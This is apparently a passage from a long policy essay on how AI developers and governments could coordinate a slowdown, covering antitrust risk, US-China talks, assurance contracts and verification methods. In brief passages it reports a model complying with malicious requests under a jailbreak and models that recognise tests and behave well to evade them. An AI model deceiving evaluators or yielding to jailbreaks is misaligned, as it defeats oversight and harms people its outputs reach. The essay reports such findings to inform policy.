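**A direct pact** to slow down carries the greatest antitrust risk. Altman and Brockman's proposal in November for shared limits would carry that risk if the companies agreed on the limits among themselves. If 30 million people pay $20 a month, and a court decides that a six-month pause made each subscription worth $2 a month less, the loss is 30 million × $2 × 6, or $360 million, and trebling it gives $1.08 billion. Claims by business customers could add much more, and a single defendant can be liable for the whole amount. But $1.08 billion is a little over 1% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public. As in the Danube case, expense alone does not make an avenue of escape unavailable, and a company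 that says it fears a global catastrophe can hardly argue that damages of this size rule out a pact.

Executives may worry more about prison, because the Sherman Act is also a criminal statute, with sentences of up to ten years. But prosecutors normally bring criminal charges only for secret price-fixing and similar schemes, and a pause that the companies announced and explained would look very different. The injunction that the *Buist* plaintiffs want is the more serious obstacle, because the companies could not pay to restore a pause that a court had blocked. Developers could prepare for that by sending a draft agreement to the Justice Department before anyone signs, and by agreeing how each would resume work safely if a court struck it down.

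## Calling for democratic dominance instead of a US-China agreement

Even if the American companies could lawfully slow down together, their agreement would not bind a laboratory in China. A developer whose real worry is a Chinese lead needs an agreement between the two governments, and the most it can do is press for one. For most of the past two years, though, Anthropic and OpenAI instead pressed for the United States and its allies to get far enough ahead to set the rules without China.

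That could weaken their excuse. Suppose a man says he had to arm himself because his brother would never make peace, and we then learn that he had spent two years urging the family not to invite his brother to talks. He may be right about his brother, but we would want someone else to confirm it.

### What the companies asked for

Amodei described the strategy in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about AI's benefits. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of advanced chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that took its side. Its worst adversaries would get the same offer only after the coalition had won, when they would do better to accept it and stop competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with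 democracies permanently dominant.

In its 2025 submissions to the White House, OpenAI also treated China as a competitor to beat. In March it asked for federal law to override state AI laws and described a contest between democratic AI and the authoritarian AI of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). It sorted countries into three tiers for American exports, with China and its close partners in the lowest, cut off from American systems. In October it urged the government to add 100 gigawatts of electricity capacity a year, because China was building power plants much faster. OpenAI's main requests did not include an agreement with China to limit AI.

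Anthropic made the fullest case for democratic dominance in *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. The paper imagines two futures. In the first, the United States has tightened its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. It has also curbed distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies write the rules. In the second, the United States has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

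Anthropic recommended closing the gaps in chip controls, restricting Chinese access to American models, and promoting American AI abroad. It also supported safety talks with Chinese experts "when possible", but thought the talks would go best if the United States had a large advantage in capabilities.

Three weeks later, however, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raised the idea of "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI, and pointed to arms-control agreements, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Yet in the same month Amodei again proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to everyone else. He hoped the whole world would eventually join. If it didn't, the coalition would be in the best position "to contain and outcompete" the regimes that remained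 committed to repression.

The third step of Amodei's September plan allowed more scope for agreement with China. He arranged the possible deals as a ladder, with bans on narrow, dangerous uses of AI on the lowest rungs, testing before release higher up, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement higher still.

Only something like the speed limit would relieve an American developer of the pressure to race China. The two countries could ban AI-designed biological weapons and still compete as fast as before. More limited agreements are still worth having, both for their own sake and as practice. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made at least one in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats that modest agreement as a starting point for more.

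In November Amodei restated the third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In 2024 he wanted the lead to come first and the offer afterwards, but he now wants his government to pursue both at once.

### The case for getting ahead

The best argument for a lead follows from Amodei's point that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. A two-year lead would leave far more time for safety work than a two-week one. Anthropic expects that in a close race companies would skip safety measures before release, and governments would be reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.

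Chip controls might also give the United States something to bargain with, because China may accept limits on AI that it would otherwise refuse if it gets chips in return. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at Chinese AI companies also complain of the chip shortage.

China could also break an agreement. Nobody has shown that outsiders could check what a Chinese lab is doing, and a lead offers some protection if China cheats. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Chinese developers' safety record is not reassuring either. According to Anthropic, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. American government testers found that a model from the Chinese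 company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

Finally, Anthropic thinks the CCP would be dangerous even with an AI that worked perfectly. Dictators have always needed people to spy on and arrest others, and some of those people refuse. AI could do the work without them. The surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang makes this concern hard to dismiss. It also makes a developer's claim that its rival would be a worse builder much stronger when the rival is China than when it is another company in San Francisco.

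But a lead makes AI safer only if somebody uses it to slow down, and in Anthropic's good scenario for 2028 nobody seems to. The American lead "is growing", and American labs are releasing models far more capable than their previous ones. If the labs were slowing down for safety, their lead would be shrinking. The September essay partly addresses this problem, because in it Amodei does want to use some of the lead.

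Anthropic's account of China also suggests that the United States could slow down more than its lead alone would allow. Anthropic says Chinese labs stay close by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and distilling American models. A lab that depends on copying the leader can't easily overtake it. *America First*, a newsletter article, therefore asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI development by itself, if no other country can produce a frontier model.

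Suppose that the American lead is nine months, and that Chinese labs would progress at half their present speed without new American models to copy. American developers could then pause for 18 months, rather than nine, before Chinese labs caught up. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic also says that Chinese labs have world-class researchers, who would keep working during a pause. Still, the more Chinese labs depend on copying American models, the weaker the excuse that American developers cannot slow down because of China.

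### How it looks from Beijing

A country that tries to make itself safe by getting ahead can create what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which the measures one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. The other state responds, and both can end up in more danger than before, even if neither wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

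AI that finds flaws in software fits this description well. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. The same skill can be used to break into computers. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. A Chinese official could say the same about Washington, since an American lab did build it first. One Chinese security analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords when the other side mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

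The news that followed would hardly have reassured Chinese officials. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. There may be good reasons for such work, but Anthropic also describes an overwhelming American advantage as "a powerful deterrent to aggression", and China is unlikely to see that advantage as purely defensive. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the advantage Amodei wants.

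In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed more than ten years after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to work out how to manage their nuclear rivalry. The counterpart replied that things "did not end well" for the Soviets. This was only one remark, but it shows how badly people in Beijing could take a phrase like "eternal 1991", since the Soviet Union ceased to exist that year.

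Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place. They still think the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that slows both countries.

Pressure can make a deal more or less likely. Suppose Beijing values catching up at 5, losing the race at 0, and a deal that leaves it second but safe at 2. If it sees a 60% chance of catching up, racing is worth 3 and it refuses the deal. If chip controls cut that chance to 30%, racing is worth only 1.5 and it accepts. But if Beijing also comes to believe that the Americans would use their lead to contain it, the deal may be worth only 1, and it refuses again even though the controls worked as intended.

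A developer that lobbies for controls may therefore be helping to bring about an agreement, while its talk of winning makes one less likely.

### What China says it wants

China's official position has been fairly consistent. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI and using technological monopolies to disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2025, China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In Washington in September 2026, Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, told a dinner in New York in November that the two countries should make cooperation the main theme and manage their differences properly, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026).

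China gives up very little by making such statements. It would gain from looser chip controls whatever it thought about safety, and a government can praise human control while its companies race. China has not promised to slow down in any of these statements. But they do show that it has already turned down one proposal, a club of other countries that keeps chips from it. A developer that proposes this club and then reports that China won't cooperate has learned little about whether China would accept something else.

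In June, the Toda Peace Institute, which studies conflict, published a criticism of the club, Jordan Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). Ryan agrees with Amodei about the scale of the danger and welcomes his call for binding regulation, but points out that an engineered disease or an escaped AI would not stop at the club's borders. He argues that inspectors have to see the places where the risks are, including in countries that nobody trusts, and that people are more likely to keep rules they helped write. He notes that the nuclear age produced alliances but also the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which were meant for rivals as well as friends.

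The nuclear precedent is less egalitarian than this makes it sound. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while everyone else promised not to build any, which left everyone else in a kind of permanent second place. The treaty is better evidence that rivals can share institutions than that they must share them on equal terms. Jordan Ryan is more convincing on timing. He admits that checking compliance is hard, and recalls that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons after a decade of work. He infers that governments should start designing inspections early, whereas Anthropic would prefer to build the lead first.

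### The hotline

At the end of Xi's visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They did so without waiting for a commanding American lead. Their announcements, as given in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The countries had already held a first round of AI talks as part of their economic consultations, as China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) reports, and they planned the next for November.

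The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted those talks to cover the warning channel and an exchange of standards for testing large models. That would move towards the middle of Amodei's ladder. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri similarly proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

The hotline doesn't slow anyone's AI development. Even how it would work as a warning system was still unclear in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Washington-Moscow hotline, set up in 1963, didn't limit any weapons either, and the first agreement to limit long-range missiles came nine years later.

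Still, the hotline weakens the claim that an agreement with China was never possible. A US president who has repeatedly dismissed fears about AI and the leader of the world's most powerful authoritarian state agreed on it within weeks of the first calls for a slowdown by the heads of the American labs. Four months earlier, Anthropic had been advising the US government to build its lead and had assumed that talks would go better later.

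The two governments have begun to use this way out, so the companies' lobbying can hardly have closed it. Anthropic does not run American foreign policy, and the main chip controls date from October 2022, two years before Amodei's coalition essay. At worst, the companies made an agreement harder to reach by adding to the distrust on both sides, though nobody knows how much harder. But a developer that added to this distrust can't fairly cite it as a reason to think an agreement impossible.

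### Rivals who kept their missiles

The Cold War offers a rough test of whether a lead helps. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, about as large a lead as a country can have. It proposed putting atomic energy under international control and offered to give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to stop its programme while the Americans still had their bombs, and it tested a bomb in 1949.

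The American lead in nuclear weapons did not always prevent agreement. In 1963 the Americans had several times as many warheads as the Soviets, but the two countries still agreed, with Britain, to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground. The Americans and Soviets agreed to more ambitious limits in 1972, when they were closer to equal. They froze the number of their long-range missile launchers and sharply restricted missile defences. The limits on defences were an answer to the security dilemma. A missile shield would have let its owner strike first without fear of retaliation, so each side agreed to remain vulnerable.

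The United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, so neither had to trust the other with its survival. Their arms agreements also had gaps. The 1972 agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides put more warheads on each missile.

The Cold War also offers a good example of combining pressure with negotiation. In 1979 NATO announced that it would station new American missiles in Western Europe to match the Soviet Union's, but it offered from the start to negotiate limits on both. The missiles began to arrive in 1983, and the Soviets walked out of the talks. They later returned, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of that range. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to the pressure and how much to Mikhail Gorbachev.

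AI differs from missiles in ways that make an agreement harder. Satellites can count missile silos but can't measure how capable a model is. A country with half as many warheads as its rival could still deter an attack, whereas a country slightly behind in AI might fall much further behind if the leader's models were building their successors. Amodei compares a nation three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, neither side can comfortably accept being second, even briefly. There is also less time to negotiate, because Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and the talks that led to the 1972 agreements took two and a half years.

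Agreement is easier for AI than for missiles in one respect: an AI that nobody can control endangers its builder first, while a missile in its silo is little danger to the country that owns it. An American official in 1972 had no reason to want fewer American missiles unless the Soviets limited theirs. A government that believed the warnings about AI would have some reason to slow down even if its rival didn't, so it would need less persuading to agree to a joint slowdown.

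### Doing both

Countries can pursue a lead and an agreement at the same time, as NATO members did in 1979. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends roughly this approach for AI. It wants Congress to make sure companies can build data centres in America. It also wants the government to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking compliance.

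The two aims conflict when the lead has no limit, because any agreement to slow down would get in the way of an ever-growing advantage, and the other side knows this. A fixed lead is easier to reconcile with a deal. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests allowing exports while holding the American advantage in computing power at a steady, favourable level rather than maximizing it. China might not accept that either, but the terms would be clear. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further and propose that the United States and China jointly lead a coalition to halt the most dangerous work.

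Amodei's present position is weakest where it talks about holding the line on export controls. Chip controls are a bargaining tool only if the United States would relax some of them in return for concessions. If the controls stay whatever China does, they may still slow China down, but they give it no reason to agree to anything. Amodei could reply that the reward might take another form, such as access to medical AI, or that the controls should stay until inspections have been shown to work. Either reply would be reasonable, but Beijing would need to know which one he means.

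So a developer that is really doing both should be able to say what China would get for slowing down, and should be willing to give up some of the lead it asks for. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small concession of this kind, though the company asked China for nothing in return.

Anthropic should also lobby for a US-China agreement as hard as it lobbies for a democratic lead. In the June essay, Amodei named two bills on chip exports, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a good first step. In November he welcomed the hotline in a footnote. A chief executive can't negotiate a treaty, but he can tell Congress and the White House exactly which agreement with China he wants. AI Impacts, a research group, asks what would stop Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei if they all decided they wanted a mutual pause. They would need China's leader, among others, and the group wonders whether the obstacle is that none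 of them can contact him directly.

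## Turning "if others do" into a binding agreement

Suppose the heads of the American labs and China's leader got on a call and each promised to slow down if the others did. None of them would know exactly what they had to do, because they would not have settled whether Meta counts as one of the others, how much they must slow down, or who would notice if somebody didn't. Each could keep racing without clearly breaking the promise, because nobody could show that the others had slowed.

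Rivals can rely on a conditional promise only if it answers seven questions. The answers here are invented, to show how specific they need to be:

| Question | A usable answer |
|---|---|
| Who are the others? | Every firm with at least 5% of the computing power at the frontier |
| What triggers the slowdown? | Firms with 75% of that computing power have signed |
| What must each firm limit? | Large training runs, automated AI research and new releases |
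| Who checks? | The same outside evaluators at every firm |
| Who rules on disputes? | A panel of three, within 14 days |
| What ends it? | Twelve months pass, unless the firms renew it |
| What happens to a defector? | It loses a large deposit, and the others may resume |

Deciding what to limit is hard. If developers agreed only to stop releasing models, they could still train new ones and use them internally to speed up research on the next, so the race would continue out of public view. A cap on the computing power used for training would prevent that, but a developer could use its spare chips to run thousands of AI agents looking for better training methods. If the agreement limited automated research as well, someone would have to examine what those agents do and decide which of them are really working on safety.

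Disputes need quick decisions. One firm will say that a training run is safety research, and another will say it is for a new product. If a court takes two years to decide, the slowdown will be over before the ruling.

The White House accord names its signatories and calls for outside auditors, but leaves the other questions open. According to Mascellino, the text does say that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

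### Contracts that bind everyone at once

An assurance contract binds the people who sign it only once enough of them have signed. Many crowdfunding sites work this way. They charge backers only if a project reaches its target, so nobody has to pay for part of a film that the director can't afford to finish.

In one version of the two labs' prisoner's dilemma, each lab gets 4 if both slow, 2 if both race, and 5 if it races while the other slows. A contract to slow could take effect only if both labs sign. If its rival signs, a lab then gets 4 by signing and 2 by refusing. If its rival refuses, both labs race and the lab gets 2 whether or not it signs. Signing can't leave the lab worse off, so it can sign without knowing what its rival will do. The contract still needs a penalty, because a lab could sign and then race to get 5. A penalty of more than 1 is enough if cheating is always detected.

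An assurance contract removes the most common reason for not slowing down, which is the fear of doing so alone. A developer that turns down a fair contract needs some other reason, such as doubts about enforcement or about antitrust law.

With more than two firms, much depends on how many have to sign. Suppose five firms hold all the computing power at the frontier:

| Firm | Share of computing power | Will slow if the slowdown covers |
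|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% |
| B | 25% | 70% |
| C | 20% | 60% |
| D | 15% | 90% |
| E | 10% | never |

Each firm counts its own share towards the total. If A slowed alone, the slowdown would cover 30%, far below the 70% it requires. B, C and D would also fall short if they slowed alone, so all of them race, and each can truthfully say that it would slow if enough others did.

Now someone draws up a contract that takes effect once firms with 90% of the computing power have signed. No one has to slow down when A signs, or when B and C bring the total to 75%. When D signs, the total reaches 90%, and all four have to slow down on the same day. Each has the coverage it asked for, and they could have signed in any order.

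A threshold of 75% might work better, because D can block the agreement at 90% by refusing to sign. With the lower threshold, A, B and C can start without D, which then knows that joining would bring the total to the 90% it wants.

If C raises its condition from 60% to 95%, no combination of firms can meet all its members' conditions. E never signs, so the total cannot exceed 90% and C stays out. A, B and D have 70% between them, which satisfies A and B but not D. Once D leaves, A and B have only 55%, so they drop out too. C still sounds willing to slow down, but nothing the other three could do would meet its condition. C may have a good reason for that condition if E is reckless enough to be dangerous with a tenth of the computing power. But then C should ask for a way to restrain E instead of blaming A, B and D for the race.

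The contract must also specify when to measure the shares. Suppose A, B, C and D stop buying chips during the slowdown while E, a small firm that never signed, doubles its computing power. The total rises from 100 units to 110, and the four signatories hold 82% of it. If firms may leave when coverage falls below their conditions, D leaves. A, B and C then hold 68%, so A and B leave as well, and the agreement ends. Measuring shares only on the day of signing would avoid this, but the signatories would have to stay in while E caught up.

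### Two treaties

Governments have used both generous and strict versions of this rule. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was to take effect at the start of 1989 if at least 11 parties representing two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 had ratified it. It took effect on time, and nearly every country later joined. Because the rule used figures from 1986, no country could change its share by using more of the chemicals after the talks. The protocol also discouraged countries from staying out by requiring members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year.

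The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it, so any one of them can block it. More than 170 countries have ratified, but thirty years later the treaty is still not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify it. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

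An AI agreement that named every frontier lab as a required party would give each of them the same veto. But the test ban's negotiators chose their rule because a country that keeps testing bombs may gain a military advantage over everyone who stopped, whereas a country that keeps using ozone-destroying chemicals does damage roughly in proportion to how much it uses. AI could resemble either case. The Montreal rule is better if a lab with 10% of the computing power would take years to catch up, but if that lab could build something catastrophic within months, the others would be right to insist on including it.

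The organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty built a worldwide network of monitoring stations without waiting for the remaining countries to ratify, and the network has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. AI developers could likewise let evaluators in before any limit takes effect. But the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it is in force, so only part of the checking can start early.

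### Pausing when a model fails a test

Under Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme, the pause instead begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and it extends to similar models at other companies. As Felstead describes it, researchers then investigate the capability and try to reduce the risk, and work resumes once the model meets safety thresholds the developers set in advance.

The scheme could appeal to a company that doubts the danger, because the company doesn't have to agree today that AI is moving too fast. If it is right that its models are safe, it should expect them to pass, so it would lose little by signing unless someone else's model fails.

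Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing, which differ mainly in what makes developers comply. In the voluntary version, each developer decides whether to pause and faces public criticism if it doesn't. This version could start immediately, but like any voluntary pledge, it would probably fail in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that expects to dominate the market can put up with some bad publicity.

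In the second version, developers formally agree to pause. The agreement can include penalties but carries the antitrust risk that worries Felstead. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, which runs the tests and tells them when to pause. No company then evaluates itself, and the auditor can examine secrets that a rival should not see. But, like the evaluators that Anthropic's leaked bill would have allowed, the auditor would be paid by the companies it may have to stop. The fourth version is a law that requires the tests and the pauses. It takes the longest to enact, but it is the only version that binds a company like E, which would never sign an agreement.

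All four versions depend on good tests. Scher (2026) warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that evaluators lack reliable methods for testing models that can recognise a test. A dangerous model that behaves well during the test would not trigger the pause. "Similar models" also needs a definition, or rivals could avoid pausing by claiming that their models are different.

### A pledge by the researchers

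Employees of AI companies could also make a conditional promise. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, published online in May 2026, proposes that each researcher promise to stop working on AI capabilities for K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab make the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work but work only on safety. The paper suggests seven labs, two of them Chinese (Alibaba and DeepSeek), and leaves N and K open until a survey finds what researchers would accept.

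The idea for the pledge came from synthetic biologists' decision to stop work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Until the pledge took effect, signatories' names would stay secret, and a website would show how many people had signed at each lab without naming the labs.

Requiring N signatures at every lab gives each lab's staff a veto, as in the test-ban treaty. If each lab independently had an 80% chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven reaching it would be only 21%. Leaving out the two Chinese labs would raise that to 33%, but researchers elsewhere might then be less willing to take part.

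The personal risks are considerable. A foreign researcher on an American work visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find another sponsor. The website would also need to confirm where people worked without alerting their employers, and the proposal concedes that there is probably no risk-free way to do so. Apart from their colleagues' disapproval, the proposal includes no penalty for people who sign and then keep working.

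A walkout would also achieve less as AI does more of the research. One reader raised a version of this objection, and the proposal's author agreed that researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact. But the tallies could be useful even if the pledge never took effect. If half of a developer's best researchers had signed, the developer would find it harder to claim that slowing down would make it lose them.

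### How much checking is enough?

An agreement can work even if verification misses some cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping the agreement is worth 4. Cheating is worth 2 if the rival notices in time and goes back to racing, and 5 otherwise. If the chance of the rival doing so is p, cheating is worth 2p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 3p, on average, so it stops being worthwhile once p reaches 1/3.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries in much the same way and finds that, with payoffs chosen for illustration, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. This is encouraging because it suggests that verification doesn't have to be perfect. But a country that cheated anyway would still get away with it about two times in three, so the agreement relies on governments weighing the odds sensibly.

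Gan also finds that monitoring has to improve as a pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips while their research stands still, so one that starts cheating later can advance faster. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a paused leader if it cheated from the start. If it waited two years, it would need less than six. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so both countries would have to pay for more monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring would cost them more than they gain from the pause. If it were half as expensive, the pause could last almost 32 months, and if it were twice as expensive, neither country would agree to start.

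The dates mean little, since they depend on invented payoffs. But the reasoning suggests that an agreement should limit purchases of chips as well as their use, and that closely matched rivals have to check on each other more often. In the model, a country that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

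Chips are the easiest part of AI to track because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking for undeclared sites with suppliers' records, satellite and infrared images, and inspections. It also suggests copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the design of nuclear facilities. Similar checks could confirm that a data centre has no hidden room full of chips.

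*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, while only four include devices on the chips. But a right to inspect is useful only if someone exercises it. Scher points out that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which may not refuse, but none has ever done so.

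An inspector can't tell what chips are doing from their location alone, because the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. Researchers are trying to detect from the outside which task the chips are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia chip drew during various tasks, including training disguised as ordinary service to customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a declared cluster of chips, but doesn't try to find undeclared clusters.

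*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the hardware-level methods best suited to treaties mostly need more research or are still speculative, while those that governments could use now would be of limited help. An agreement between American companies could start with simpler checks. Evaluators could compare a company's records with its electricity and cloud bills, and American courts can punish a company that falsifies its records.

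### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators working inside a company might be able to tell whether a training run is safe and what it is for, which counting chips can't show. Amodei called them the key step in verifying any commitment on pace. They can also catch problems that tests of a finished model miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

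Anthropic gave METR this kind of access in October 2026. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should own no shares in a company they assess. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

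METR soon assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is close to what a pacing agreement would need. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain which evidence was missing.

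Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it raises a difficulty. The best proof that a company has slowed down is a detailed account of its research, which a rival could use to catch up. Evaluators could see everything a company does but tell the others only whether it kept to the limit. The companies would then have to trust the evaluators, which is easier if the same evaluators work with all of them. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

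OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research group Transluce, describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

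Altman had promised outsiders employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the pilot exists but agrees that it falls short of the promise. He quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, so readers at least know that something is missing.

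None of the four projects is designed to measure how fast OpenAI's models are improving, so the company could do well in all of them while doubling that rate. Both companies also host their evaluators voluntarily, and either could remove them just when a slowdown became expensive. An agreement would need to require both companies to keep the evaluators until it ended.

### Progress that leaves little trace

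Improvements in algorithms, the methods for training and running models, are the hardest to check. They let a developer get a more capable model from the same chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model now takes 100 times as much computing power as an agreement allows, it will fit under the limit in a little over four years at the slowest of these rates and in less than 14 months at the fastest.

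Much of this research needs very little equipment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher reports that about half of these innovations took less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Barnett concludes that only very tight limits on computing power would dramatically slow this kind of progress.

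A lab that found a better algorithm in secret would still struggle to exploit it. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger, more visible clusters to find out which will scale. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the code for every large training run, which would make it hard for the lab to use its algorithm in those runs.

Scher lists 28 ways to check on AI research and thinks whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work would be best at finding secret projects. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Perhaps a few tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier of AI, so a large secret project would have to recruit from a group that inspectors could interview. That advantage will disappear if AI systems take over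 the research, because a secret data centre would no longer need many people. Scher considers such data centres the most difficult challenge.

An agreement can account for some undetected progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban large training runs and have officials monitor medium-sized ones. If the medium-sized runs began to produce unexpectedly capable models, officials would know that algorithms had improved and could lower the limits.

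With the companies' cooperation, evaluators could already check how many chips each one has declared, how much computing power its large training runs use, and when it releases new models. They can't yet prove that a company has declared everything its chips are doing, that no country has a secret data centre, or that nobody has found a better algorithm. These gaps are a good reason to sign for one year instead of five and to set limits well below the level that seems dangerous, but they don't justify refusing to sign, because an agreement can deter cheating even while it can't rule it out.

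## How to tell a serious attempt from a statement

A developer can publish a detailed draft agreement while hoping that nobody signs it. If developers have a duty to seek coordination, someone has to judge whether a company really tried, without direct knowledge of what its executives intended. Judges have faced the same problem with governments that promised to negotiate and with employers legally required to do so. They mostly look at what a party offered and what it did in the meantime.

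### Disarmament talks and a seabed

Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every member, including the five countries allowed to keep nuclear weapons, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline and gives no way to tell whether a country is only pretending to negotiate.

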